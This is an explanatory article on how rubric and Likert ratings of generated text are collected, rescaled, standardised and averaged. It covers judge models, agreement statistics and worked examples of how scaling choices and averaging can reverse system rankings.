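# Rubric scores for generated text: how Likert ratings are rescaled and averaged, and what a single mean hides

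## What is a rubric rating, and how does it become one number?

A rubric rating is a number that a rater gives a text by following a rubric, a set of written instructions that list the qualities to look for and define each score. The rater may be a person or a language model prompted to rate text, called a judge model. Researchers use these ratings to compare text-generating systems on tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising an article or proposing a study. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, call human evaluation the gold standard for generated text, but note that researchers are under pressure to skip it because automatic methods are cheaper and faster.

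An item is one generated text, a system is the model or method that produced it, and a dimension is one quality that the rubric covers, such as novelty or clarity.

### From texts to a ranking

An evaluation that ends in a single score per system usually runs as follows.

1. The evaluators choose the dimensions. No standard set exists. In a survey of 89 papers from two 2018 conferences, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, counted fluency 13 times, while 25 other criteria turned up only once each.
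2. They pick a scale and write anchors, the descriptions attached to its points. Five points was the most common length in that survey; van der Lee and colleagues themselves recommend seven, with clear verbal labels.
3. They collect ratings. The papers in the survey had a median of four human raters and 100 items.
4. If the scales differ, they convert the ratings to a common range, often 0 to 1, so that a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.75.
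5. They average over raters to get a score for each item, and over items to get a mean for each system on each dimension. The set of means, kept apart, is the system's profile.
6. They average the profile into one number, the composite, and sort the systems by it.

In symbols, let $x_{sidr}$ be the score that rater $r$ gives to item $i$ from system $s$ on dimension $d$. With $R$ raters, $n$ items and $D$ dimensions, the composite is

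$$C_s=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}x_{sidr}$$

This version weights every dimension equally and lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, a property called compensation. Many evaluators stop at step 5 and publish the profile, leaving the last step to readers.

### A rubric in use

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, built a benchmark for the stage of research before anyone has a question. A system must turn a vague hunch into a research proposal. The benchmark has 52 hunches across four scientific fields. Forty hint at their field, and twelve are only metaphors, such as a remark about luggage that fits after someone rearranges it. Yu and Qiu compare InciteResearch, their own chain of prompted agents, with a plain prompt to a language model.

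Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, score each proposal from 1 to 5 for novelty, feasibility and impact. The prompt assigns the judge the role of a tough but fair reviewer and defines each point on the scale. A proposal earns a 3 for novelty if it recombines known ideas, applies them in a new setting or makes an incremental update; a 4 requires some aspect that existing work lacks. A 2 for feasibility means the proposal faces serious technical difficulties and its method relies on immature techniques or many untested assumptions. Impact excludes short-term citations. Feasibility excludes budget and computing power, so an evaluation that includes them would measure something different under the same name.

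The judge returns all three scores in one structured record, with a short reason for each. Yu and Qiu instruct it to work out its reasoning before choosing a score. But each score comes before its reason in the record, so any reasoning that shapes the score has to happen before the judge starts writing.

Suppose one judge gives a proposal 4, 3 and 5 on three dimensions, and the other gives it 4, 2 and 4. Averaging the judges' scores gives the proposal a profile of 4, 2.5 and 4.5. Yu and Qiu average over proposals and five repeated runs, and report 4.250, 3.092 and 4.397 for InciteResearch against 3.671, 3.437 and 3.806 for the plain prompt. They don't combine the dimensions, but averaging them (step 6) gives composites of 3.91 and 3.64, which rank InciteResearch first.

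Averaging over items also involves choosing how to weight them. The published overall means almost exactly match the midpoint between the mean for the 40 hunches that hint at a field and the mean for the 12 metaphors, so each metaphor counts more than three times as much as each of the other hunches. With this weighting, InciteResearch leads by 0.58 points on novelty. Weighting all 52 hunches equally would reduce the lead to 0.42.

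### Likert ratings, Likert scales and overall scores

Papers often call scores like these "Likert scale" ratings, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) describes a Likert scale in the strict sense as a set of statements that together capture one phenomenon, usually answered on the same range from disagreement to agreement. The researcher adds or averages the answers. To measure fluency this way, an evaluator could ask for agreement with "the text reads smoothly", "the sentences connect" and "I had to reread parts of it". According to *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales*, the researcher usually reverses the scores for negatively worded statements, like the last of these, and then sums all the scores.

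Such a total separates texts more finely than one rating can, because five seven-point answers add up to anything from 5 to 35. The evaluator can also check whether the answers are consistent with one another, which a single rating does not allow. The answers may be inconsistent. *If Gordon Allport was right*, a study of personality questionnaires, warns that an agree-or-disagree format does not by itself turn a list of statements into a meaningful scale.

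Evaluations of generated text rarely combine Likert answers as the method intends. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers and found that only one of the 37 using Likert scales did so. In practice, a Likert rating is a single score on a short ordered scale. Statisticians disagree about whether it is valid to average such scores, since the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. A composite of novelty, feasibility and impact is not a strict Likert scale either, because these are different qualities of a proposal and are not expected to rise and fall together.

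An evaluator can avoid the composite by asking raters directly for one overall score. Van der Lee and colleagues describe a disagreement about this approach. Some researchers prefer a single overall score because scores on separate dimensions often correlate so highly that raters seem unable to tell the dimensions apart. Others argue that overall quality is too abstract to rate, and that evaluators should score separate criteria and weight them by importance. Van der Lee and colleagues favor separate criteria.

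Averaging the scores for each dimension can give a different number from asking judges for an overall score. *Agentic-Ideation* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used a 1-to-10 rubric to rate research ideas on novelty, significance and feasibility, with a separate overall score. The rubric describes bands of points rather than each point, and its lowest band runs from 1 to 4, so it doesn't define how a 2 differs from a 4. Four judge models gave the paper's own system 6.74, 7.78 and 6.12 on the three dimensions, which average 6.88, but the overall score was 6.67. For all six systems compared, the overall score was between 0.2 and 0.33 points below the average. The judges may have given the weakest dimension more than a third of the weight, or they may have held the whole idea to a stricter standard than its parts. The scores are consistent with either explanation. The choice of score also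 affects the ranking. SciPIP, one of the five competing systems, ranks second by the average and fifth by the overall score, although the competitors' scores are so close that this difference may be noise.

### Choices made when collecting ratings

Evaluators who use human raters must decide how many to recruit, whether to hide which system wrote each item, and what order to show the items in. Raters tire and shift their standards as they go, so van der Lee and colleagues recommend a random or balanced order. Judge models have additional settings, which papers do not always report.

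A judge can score all dimensions in a single call or score each one in a separate call. Yu and Qiu use a single call. So does *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), where GPT-4o scores six criteria together but sees only one piece of feedback at a time.

 

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) instead gives the judge one criterion at a time in its main runs. This is meant to limit halo, the spread of a rater's general impression into the scores for separate dimensions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that separate calls halved halo in a test on student essays. However, scoring each dimension separately requires more calls. For Yu and Qiu's 52 proposals, two judges and three dimensions, it would raise the count from 104 to 312 for each system and run.

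Evaluators also decide whether to accept fractions. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) specifies a whole number from 0 to 4, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, let both people and models give fractional scores. Judges sometimes return a score that isn't on the scale. Sunkavalli's essays were scored in steps of 40, and when a judge returned 100, halfway between 80 and 120, a rule fixed in advance changed it to 80.

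A fractional score can also come from the judge's uncertainty. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could write, and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can take their weighted mean. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses a 0-to-100 scale, a judge that puts 60% on 30 and 40% on 40 yields a score of 34 instead of the most likely number, 30. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean often differs little from the most likely number when the prompt has the judge write out its reasoning first, because the judge is then nearly certain of one score.

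Evaluators can estimate the same probabilities by asking the model repeatedly, as *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) does with 20 calls per score. How much the answers vary depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At 0, it should always choose the most likely word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation among the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the mean scores and the known order of the responses stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures, so the noise largely averaged out.

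Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate of repeated verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Sunkavalli kept the temperature at 0.7 and made at least three calls per essay to measure the variation. He concluded that averaging calls makes a judge's score more stable but not more accurate.

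### Measures of agreement

Two raters can rank items in the same order but give them different scores. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* distinguishes reliability, the ability of a measurement to tell objects apart, from agreement, the degree to which scores are identical. Common statistics differ in how much of each they capture.

Correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation uses their ranks. Neither changes if one rater scores every text higher by the same amount.

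Weighted kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap, which is why Yu and Qiu chose it for their five-point scores.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to items at random. It works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing.

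The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. If one rater scores steadily lower than another, this reduces the absolute-agreement form of the ICC but doesn't affect the consistency form.

For the absolute agreement of a single rater, the formula that Li and colleagues use amounts to a ratio of variances:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{items}}+V_{\text{raters}}+V_{\text{rest}}}$$

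The three variances come from differences between items, differences between raters, and whatever variation remains. An analysis of variance gives a mean square $Q$ for each source. With $n$ items and $k$ raters, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is $Q_{\text{rest}}$, $V_{\text{items}}$ is $(Q_{\text{items}}-Q_{\text{rest}})/k$, and $V_{\text{raters}}$ is $(Q_{\text{raters}}-Q_{\text{rest}})/n$.

Take three items. Rater A gives them 1, 2 and 3, and rater B gives them 3, 4 and 5. Nothing remains once the two-point gap between the raters is accounted for, so $V_{\text{rest}}$ is 0. The items' mean scores are 2, 3 and 4, so $Q_{\text{items}}$ is 2, and dividing by two raters makes $V_{\text{items}}$ 1. The raters' means are 2 and 4, so $Q_{\text{raters}}$ is 6, and dividing by three items makes $V_{\text{raters}}$ 2. The ICC is therefore 1 / (1 + 2 + 0), or 0.33. Other statistics applied to the same six numbers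 give very different answers:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency, single rater | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, mean of both raters | 0.50 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rater | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, treating the steps as equal | 0.00 |

The raters differ only in severity, a rater's steady tendency to score the same items lower or higher than others do. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC, because a higher consistency value indicates a systematic difference between raters.

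*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that how much the gap matters depends on how the scores are used. An evaluator who wants only the best of the three items can rely on either rater. One who keeps every item scored 4 or higher would keep two of them on B's scores and none on A's. In a comparison of systems, B's extra two points don't change the ranking if both raters score every item, because they raise all systems equally. But if A scores one system's items and B scores the other's, the second system gains two points on a five-point scale even if its texts are no better.

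## How are ratings moved from one scale to another?

An evaluator who wants to average a novelty score from 1 to 5 with a clarity score from 1 to 10 must first put both on a common range. The usual method is to subtract the lowest possible score and divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

$$y=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

### The linear rule

Under this rule, the lowest score becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. *Evaluation of Patient and Medical Staff Satisfaction regarding Healthcare Services* applies the same formula to hospital surveys and multiplies the result by 100. To convert the 0-to-1 score to a 1-to-7 scale, an evaluator multiplies it by 6 and adds 1, so the original 4 becomes 5.5.

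Some evaluators divide the rating by the scale's maximum. A 4 out of 5 then becomes 0.80, and the lowest rating, 1, becomes 0.20. The two methods agree only when the scale starts at 0.

| Rating | Scale | Linear rule | Divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

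Readers can't convert a rating reported as "3 out of 5" unless the paper also gives the lowest point on the scale, because 3 is the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale but above the midpoint of a 0-to-5 scale.

Both methods rank the systems identically if all the scores come from one scale, but they can disagree when the scales are mixed. Suppose one system leads another by 1 point on a 1-to-5 dimension and trails it by 2.1 points on a 1-to-10 dimension. The linear rule turns these gaps into 0.25 and 0.23, so the first system ranks higher. Dividing by the maximum turns them into 0.20 and 0.21, so the second system ranks higher.

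The linear rule assumes that the steps on each scale are equal and that the end points of both scales stand for the same extremes, according to *Pooling and Comparing Noise Annoyance Scores and “High Annoyance” (HA) Responses*, a paper on noise surveys. The rule can be checked against a field experiment, *Effects of Scale, Question Location, Order of Response Alternatives, and Season*, in which people rated their annoyance on both a five-point scale (0 to 4) and an eleven-point scale (0 to 10). The linear rule would multiply the five-point score by 2.5. The best-fitting line was 0.39 + 2.41 times the score, which predicts 0.39 for a 0, 5.21 for a 2 and 10.04 for a 4.

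So the linear rule worked well on average, though individual answers followed it less closely. The line fitted in the opposite direction has a slope of 0.34 rather than the rule's 0.4, and it converts 10.04 back to 3.5 instead of 4. Multiplying the two fitted slopes gives the squared correlation, about 0.81, so people's answers on the two scales correlated at about 0.9, and no conversion formula can remove the remaining scatter.

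The assumption about end points is less reliable for judge models, which often use only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response on 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales. On the longer scale, the better response in a pair often averaged above 8 and the worse one only slightly less, with frequent ties. An 8 converts to 0.78, which looks strong but may be an ordinary score for that judge. An evaluator could instead map the lowest and highest scores the judge gave to 0 and 1, but then a single unusually bad text would change the converted scores of the other texts.

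### Standardising within each rater

The linear rule treats a lenient rater and a harsh one alike. Standardising adjusts for the difference by measuring each score against the same rater's other scores. If rater $r$ has a mean score of $m_r$ and a standard deviation of $s_r$, the standardised score, or z-score, is

$$z=\frac{x-m_r}{s_r}$$

Converting each rater's scores to z-scores gives every rater a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, used z-scores on 1-to-5 ratings because some raters may be more generous than others even when they agree on which system is better.

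In the earlier example, raters A and B scored the same items 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5. Standardising turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1, which correctly removes the difference in severity. But if A and B were equally strict and scored different items, and B's items were two points better, standardising would produce the same six numbers. A text that deserves a 3 would get a standardised score of 1 from A, as the best of a weak batch, and −1 from B, as the worst of a strong one. If A had rated only one system's texts and B only another's, both systems would have a mean of 0 whatever their quality.

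Converting ratings to z-scores removes their absolute level. A system with a mean z-score of 0.2 was rated somewhat above the average for the texts its raters saw, but those texts may all have been poor.

Dividing by the standard deviation also stretches the scores of raters who use little of the scale. A rater who gives 4, 4, 4 and 5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the one-point step from 4 to 5 becomes 2 units. For a rater who gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, one point becomes 0.55 units. The stretching is reasonable if the first rater's single 5 marks a large difference in quality, but it magnifies noise if the 5 was a whim. If a rater gives every item the same score, the z-scores are undefined because the standard deviation is 0.

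Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed that batches of unequal quality affected real rankings. WMT is an annual machine translation conference whose organisers had people score translations from 0 to 100, standardised the scores and ranked the systems. In Knowles's example, a raw score of 50 becomes 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75, but 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Batches could differ in this way simply because one contained a translation that the organisers had deliberately damaged to catch careless raters, and another contained a good human translation.

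Standardising is meant to correct for differences between raters, but it can also make the order of two systems depend on the scores of a third. Knowles removed the top system from past WMT data and recomputed the z-scores. When raters scored isolated sentences, nearly every batch covered all the systems, and the order of the remaining systems did not change in any of 21 rankings. When raters saw a whole document and scored its sentences one by one, in order, a batch was often too small to cover every system, and the order changed in 17 of 25 rankings. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places. Knowles suggests having all raters score a shared set of calibration items and calculating each rater's mean and standard deviation from those, but warns that raters may behave differently on the remaining items.

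Standardising can still make results more repeatable. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, with three translators for every text. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured the probability that every significant difference found in one simulated study would point the same way in another. Z-scores raised this probability most when some raters did far more ratings than others, or when the systems each rater saw were chosen at random. The gain was smaller when raters had equal workloads and each scored every system's translation of a given document.

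That last arrangement helped more than standardising did. For English to German, it roughly doubled the probability compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly, and they note that a more repeatable ranking could still be further from the true one. Later work, such as *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), still follows them in using z-scores.

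These results are consistent with Knowles's. When each rater gets a large, randomly assigned mix of texts, the batches are similar in quality, so a difference between two raters' means mostly reflects how severely they rate. But when each rater sees only a few long documents from a few systems, much of the difference can come from the texts.

### When the distortion is unknown

Standardising assumes that raters differ only by a shift and a stretch. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that real differences are often more complicated. One reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. Even when a shift and a stretch are enough, each reviewer may supply too few scores to estimate them. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who reported that normalising reviewers' scores was generally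 "significantly harmful".

Many researchers respond to this distortion by keeping only each reviewer's ranking. Wang and Shah ask whether the scores hold any further information. In their model, each item has a true value, and each reviewer converts it to a score using an unknown function, which can take any form that gives better items higher scores.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers are each randomly assigned one of two items. Neither reviewer compares the items, so rankings are useless, and a guess at which is better is right half the time. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better, because if one reviewer always scores higher than the other, that reviewer's item wins regardless of quality. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible distortion of the scores. If separate groups rate the two items, choosing the item with the higher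 mean still isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, even with more reviewers.

A rule that involves chance does carry one. If the scores differ by $d$, the evaluator picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(d)}{2}$$

where $w$ is any function that rises with $d$ and stays below 1, such as $d/(1+d)$. The larger the gap, the more the evaluator trusts it.

Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.4, one reviewer reports them accurately, and the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.4, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.31. If that reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.4, and the probability is 0.79. The average is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The rule does better than guessing because each reviewer would score the better item higher than the worse one. When one assignment produces a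 misleading gap, the other must therefore produce a larger gap in the right direction, and the rule is more likely to pick the higher-scored item when the gap is larger.

Despite its guarantee, the random rule still makes mistakes when both reviewers are accurate, whereas choosing the higher score is then always right. In Wang and Shah's simulation, the version with $w(d)=d/(1+d)$ made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers were accurate, and 9% fewer when one of them added a constant. Few evaluators would publish a ranking that depends partly on a random draw, so for them the theorem is mainly a warning about design. If different raters score different systems, no deterministic formula applied afterwards is safe against every kind of distortion. The argument also requires each rater's scores to follow that rater's own ranking, which Wang and Shah expect from careful reviewers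 but not necessarily from crowd workers who rush.

### Does a judge give the same answer on a new scale?

Scales can also distort scores when the rater stays the same. If a judge model's assessment of a text did not depend on the scale, the linear rule would convert its scores on different scales to the same value. Li and colleagues tested this with six judge models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and computed the absolute-agreement ICC for each model, treating its scores on the three scales as if they came from three raters.

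Average agreement was about 0.94 to 0.96 on the benchmarks STS-B (similarity in meaning between two sentences), ToxiGen (toxic text) and MoralChoice (moral dilemmas). It fell to 0.74 on MT-Bench, where judges rate answers to open-ended questions. Agreement there ranged from 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.48 for Mistral 7B, the smallest of the six judge models. Without Mistral, the average would have been 0.79, so Mistral accounts for only part of the drop.

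Changing the scale doesn't account for all of it either. The judges ran at temperature 1, so a second run on the same scale would also have produced different scores. The ICC also drops when items receive similar scores, even if the raters' scores are close to one another. On the 0-to-5 scale, the average gap between the models' mean score and the human mean was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the range) than on STS-B (10.2%), but the ICC between people and models was also lower (0.52 versus 0.91).

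To find out which scale produces the closest agreement between models' and people's scores, Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students score 150 of the items on all three scales, in sessions at least about a week apart. The table gives the ICC between the students' and the models' mean scores.

| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
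| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (true or false answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that model ratings match human ratings best on a 0-to-5 scale. But its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is only 0.013 and disappears for some models and temperatures. The 0-to-10 scale is more clearly worse overall, though it came first on MT-Bench. Each benchmark has only 25 items, so single rows are uncertain. The human raters changed scales along with the models, so it is unclear whose scoring shifted.

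In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), people rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others from 1 to 7. Ten newer judge models, all reasoning models, rated the same sentences on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. With three levels of prompt detail, this made 120 judge designs per task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every model score to the 1-to-7 range with the linear rule and compared it with the human mean.

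For sentiment, changing only the scale moved a judge's average score by 0.06 points on average and by 0.24 at most. For toxicity, the average shift was 0.19 points and the largest was 0.93, or 15.5% of the range. Relative to the scale, the largest toxicity shift is about the same size as InciteResearch's 0.58-point lead over the plain prompt on novelty. A shift that large could create or erase a similar lead between two papers that used different scales.

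The −3-to-3 scale caused most of the problems. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and without that scale the largest shift falls from 0.93 to 0.29. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think judges probably read 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but if a judge gives it 0, the linear rule converts that to 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as moderately toxic. The sentiment results support this explanation because a neutral sentence belongs at 0 on that task, and there the −3-to-3 scale did no worse than the 1-to-7 scale on average bias. Longer prompts that described every point on the scale reduced the error for toxicity.

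The scale also affected which judge looked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale.

### Do finer scales help?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, did slightly better than the two seven-point scales. Their average bias was 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for the seven-point scales, and their average error per sentence was 0.44, compared with 0.55. Part of this advantage comes from including the −3-to-3 scale. Bias was only slightly lower on the finer scales (0.07 and 0.09) than on the 1-to-7 scale alone (0.10), but the error per sentence was still lower, at 0.44 and 0.43 compared with 0.51.

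This result does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' preference for 0 to 5, because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues changed only the size of the numbers. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could answer 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, judges on the seven-point scales had to give whole numbers, while the target was an average over 10 or 15 people and could be a fraction. A judge who knew that the human mean was 4.5 would still have been half a point off. Finer scales remove this rounding error, which may explain much of their advantage.

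The studies also differ in their models and tasks. Li and colleagues used older models with reasoning turned off, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff used short sentences that didn't require open-ended judgements of quality. On toxicity, the only task the studies share, Li and colleagues' models came closest to human ratings on the 0-to-5 scale, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's had the lowest error on the 0-to-100 scale, both by small margins. The evidence therefore favors allowing fractions or fine steps when the aim is to match an average human score, but it doesn't establish a best range.

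Li and colleagues' results for MT-Bench and SummEval are the closest evidence for ratings of qualities such as novelty or feasibility, and the two sets of results favor different scales. An evaluator who needs to combine such ratings from two scales can test the conversion by having the same judge score a sample of the items on both.

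## Is it valid to average ratings that only give an order?

A mean treats the steps of a scale as equal, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5. But a rater who gives one text a 4 and another a 5 has only put them in order. Most evaluators average the scores anyway. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) reports that 31 of the papers reviewed by Amidei and colleagues treated Likert ratings as evenly spaced, and that only one of them gave a reason.

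### Ordinal and interval measurement

A measurement is ordinal if it shows which of two things has more of some quality. It is interval if it also shows how the differences compare in size. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, gives the example of a mercury thermometer. If the mercury rises 10 mm between the freezer and the fridge, and 5 mm between the fridge and the living room, the first difference in temperature is twice the second, provided mercury expands evenly. With a rubric, there is no similar way to check whether texts scored 2 and 3 differ as much as texts scored 4 and 5.

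If ratings only give an order, an evaluator could number five categories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and record the same information. The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in 1946 that researchers should use only statistics whose results don't depend on the choice of numbers. His rule allows the median and excludes the mean. However, the median can hide differences on a five-point scale, because two systems can both have a median of 4 even if one of them receives far more 5s.

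### How relabelling reverses a ranking

Suppose system A's two texts receive ratings of 1 and 5, and system B's receive 3 and 4. B has the higher mean, 3.5 to 3.0. If the evaluator changes the top category's label from 5 to 9, the order of the categories stays the same, but A now has the higher mean, 5.0 to 3.5.

The reversal is easier to understand from the share of each system's ratings at or above each point:

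| Ratings at or above | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% |

If $l_1$ is the lowest label, $g_k$ is the gap between point $k$ and the point below it, and $S_k$ is the share of ratings at or above $k$, then

$$\text{mean}=l_1+\sum_{k=2}^{5} g_k S_k$$

The steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 favor B, while the step from 4 to 5 favors A. A has the higher mean only if the step from 4 to 5 is larger than the distance from 1 to 3. If the top label is changed from 5 to 6 and the others stay the same, the two means are equal.

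No relabelling can reverse the ranking of two systems if one has at least as large a share of ratings as the other at or above every point, and a larger share at or above at least one. If B's ratings had been 3 and 5, it would have stayed ahead of A under any increasing labels. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. According to *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), the condition is also necessary, so if each system has the larger share at or above some point, some set of increasing labels reverses the order of the means.

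In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue that comparing means is a problem when two groups' cumulative shares cross, even if the steps between ratings are equal. In their invented survey, college students report sadness more often than Marines on average. But 40% of the Marines answer "never" and 30% answer "always", compared with 5% and 20% of the students, so neither group is simply sadder. A test based on ranks doesn't help, because it also reduces each group to a central tendency. They recommend checking for stochastic dominance before comparing means. Readers can do this for published ratings only if the paper reports the share of each score.

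In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how uneven the steps between labels are by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The result, $C$, is 0 when the steps are equal and 1 when a single step spans the whole scale. Relabelling the top category from 5 to 9 gives a $C$ of 0.5. For A and B to tie, $C$ must be at least 0.174, which corresponds to labels of about 1, 1.73, 2.45, 3.55 and 5.

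Kaiser and Lepinteur also measured how people use a scale. They asked British and American adults to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then to place the points of the scale along a line to show how far apart they had understood them to be. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average $C$ was 0.174, which happens to match the example. Unevenness of that size could therefore eliminate B's lead, but only if the steps widen towards the top, since wider steps at the bottom would increase it.

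In 73 economics papers on wellbeing, about 60% of the published results could change sign under some spacing of the scale points that keeps their order, and about a quarter could change sign under a plausible spacing. Precisely estimated results were much less likely to reverse. These results are based on people's ratings of their own lives, and raters who follow written anchors may space a scale differently.

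### What averaging assumes about raters

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky analyse the averaging of ratings using the economic theory of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for a particular person.

1. A system is a lottery, because it can produce many different texts, each with some probability.
2. A rating estimates the utility of one text to one annotator.
3. The mean rating therefore estimates the system's expected utility. Ranking systems by their means assumes that the annotator prefers whichever system has the higher expected utility.
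4. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person has such preferences if they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two systems (completeness) and does so consistently (transitivity). If one system ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it (continuity). Mixing the same third system into both options in equal proportion doesn't change which one the person prefers (independence).
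5. Averaging over several annotators also requires their utilities to share a scale. It is enough if they agree on the best and worst possible texts and give each of these the same score.

Independence can fail when some outputs are disastrous. An annotator may prefer one chatbot to another, but if both start to produce some offensive text, the annotator may find both unusable and no longer prefer either. Shared end points are realistic in translation, where evaluators can show every annotator a correct and an incorrect version, but much less so for stories, which can be excellent in many ways.

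Likert ratings can also reverse a preference when these conditions hold and the annotator sees the steps as equal. Suppose the annotator's utilities run from 0 to 5 and the annotator rounds each one up to a whole number. System X writes two texts worth 2.9 each, and both receive a 3. System Y writes texts worth 2.1 and 3.1, which receive a 3 and a 4. X has the higher mean utility, 2.9 to 2.6, but Y has the higher mean rating, 3.5 to 3.0. Rounding adds 0.9 to Y's mean and 0.1 to X's, and the difference of 0.8 exceeds X's true lead of 0.3. A reversal happens whenever rounding raises the worse system's mean more than the better system's, by an amount larger than the better system's true lead.

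Rounding up adds less than one point to any rating, so it can reverse only leads smaller than one point. Many published improvements are that small. But the example also depends on Y's texts lying just above the cut-offs and X's just below them. If both systems' texts are spread evenly over several points, rounding adds about half a point to each mean, and the gap between them changes little.

For tasks such as translation, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales with reference texts for both ends. For open-ended writing, they propose system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA). Each annotator reads several texts from each of two systems and estimates, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the first system is the better writer. The evaluator averages these estimates and tests whether the average differs from 50%. To remove annotators who don't understand probability, the evaluator can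 also ask for the chance that the second system is better and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. In SPA, annotators decide how much weight to give a system's worst texts relative to its best.

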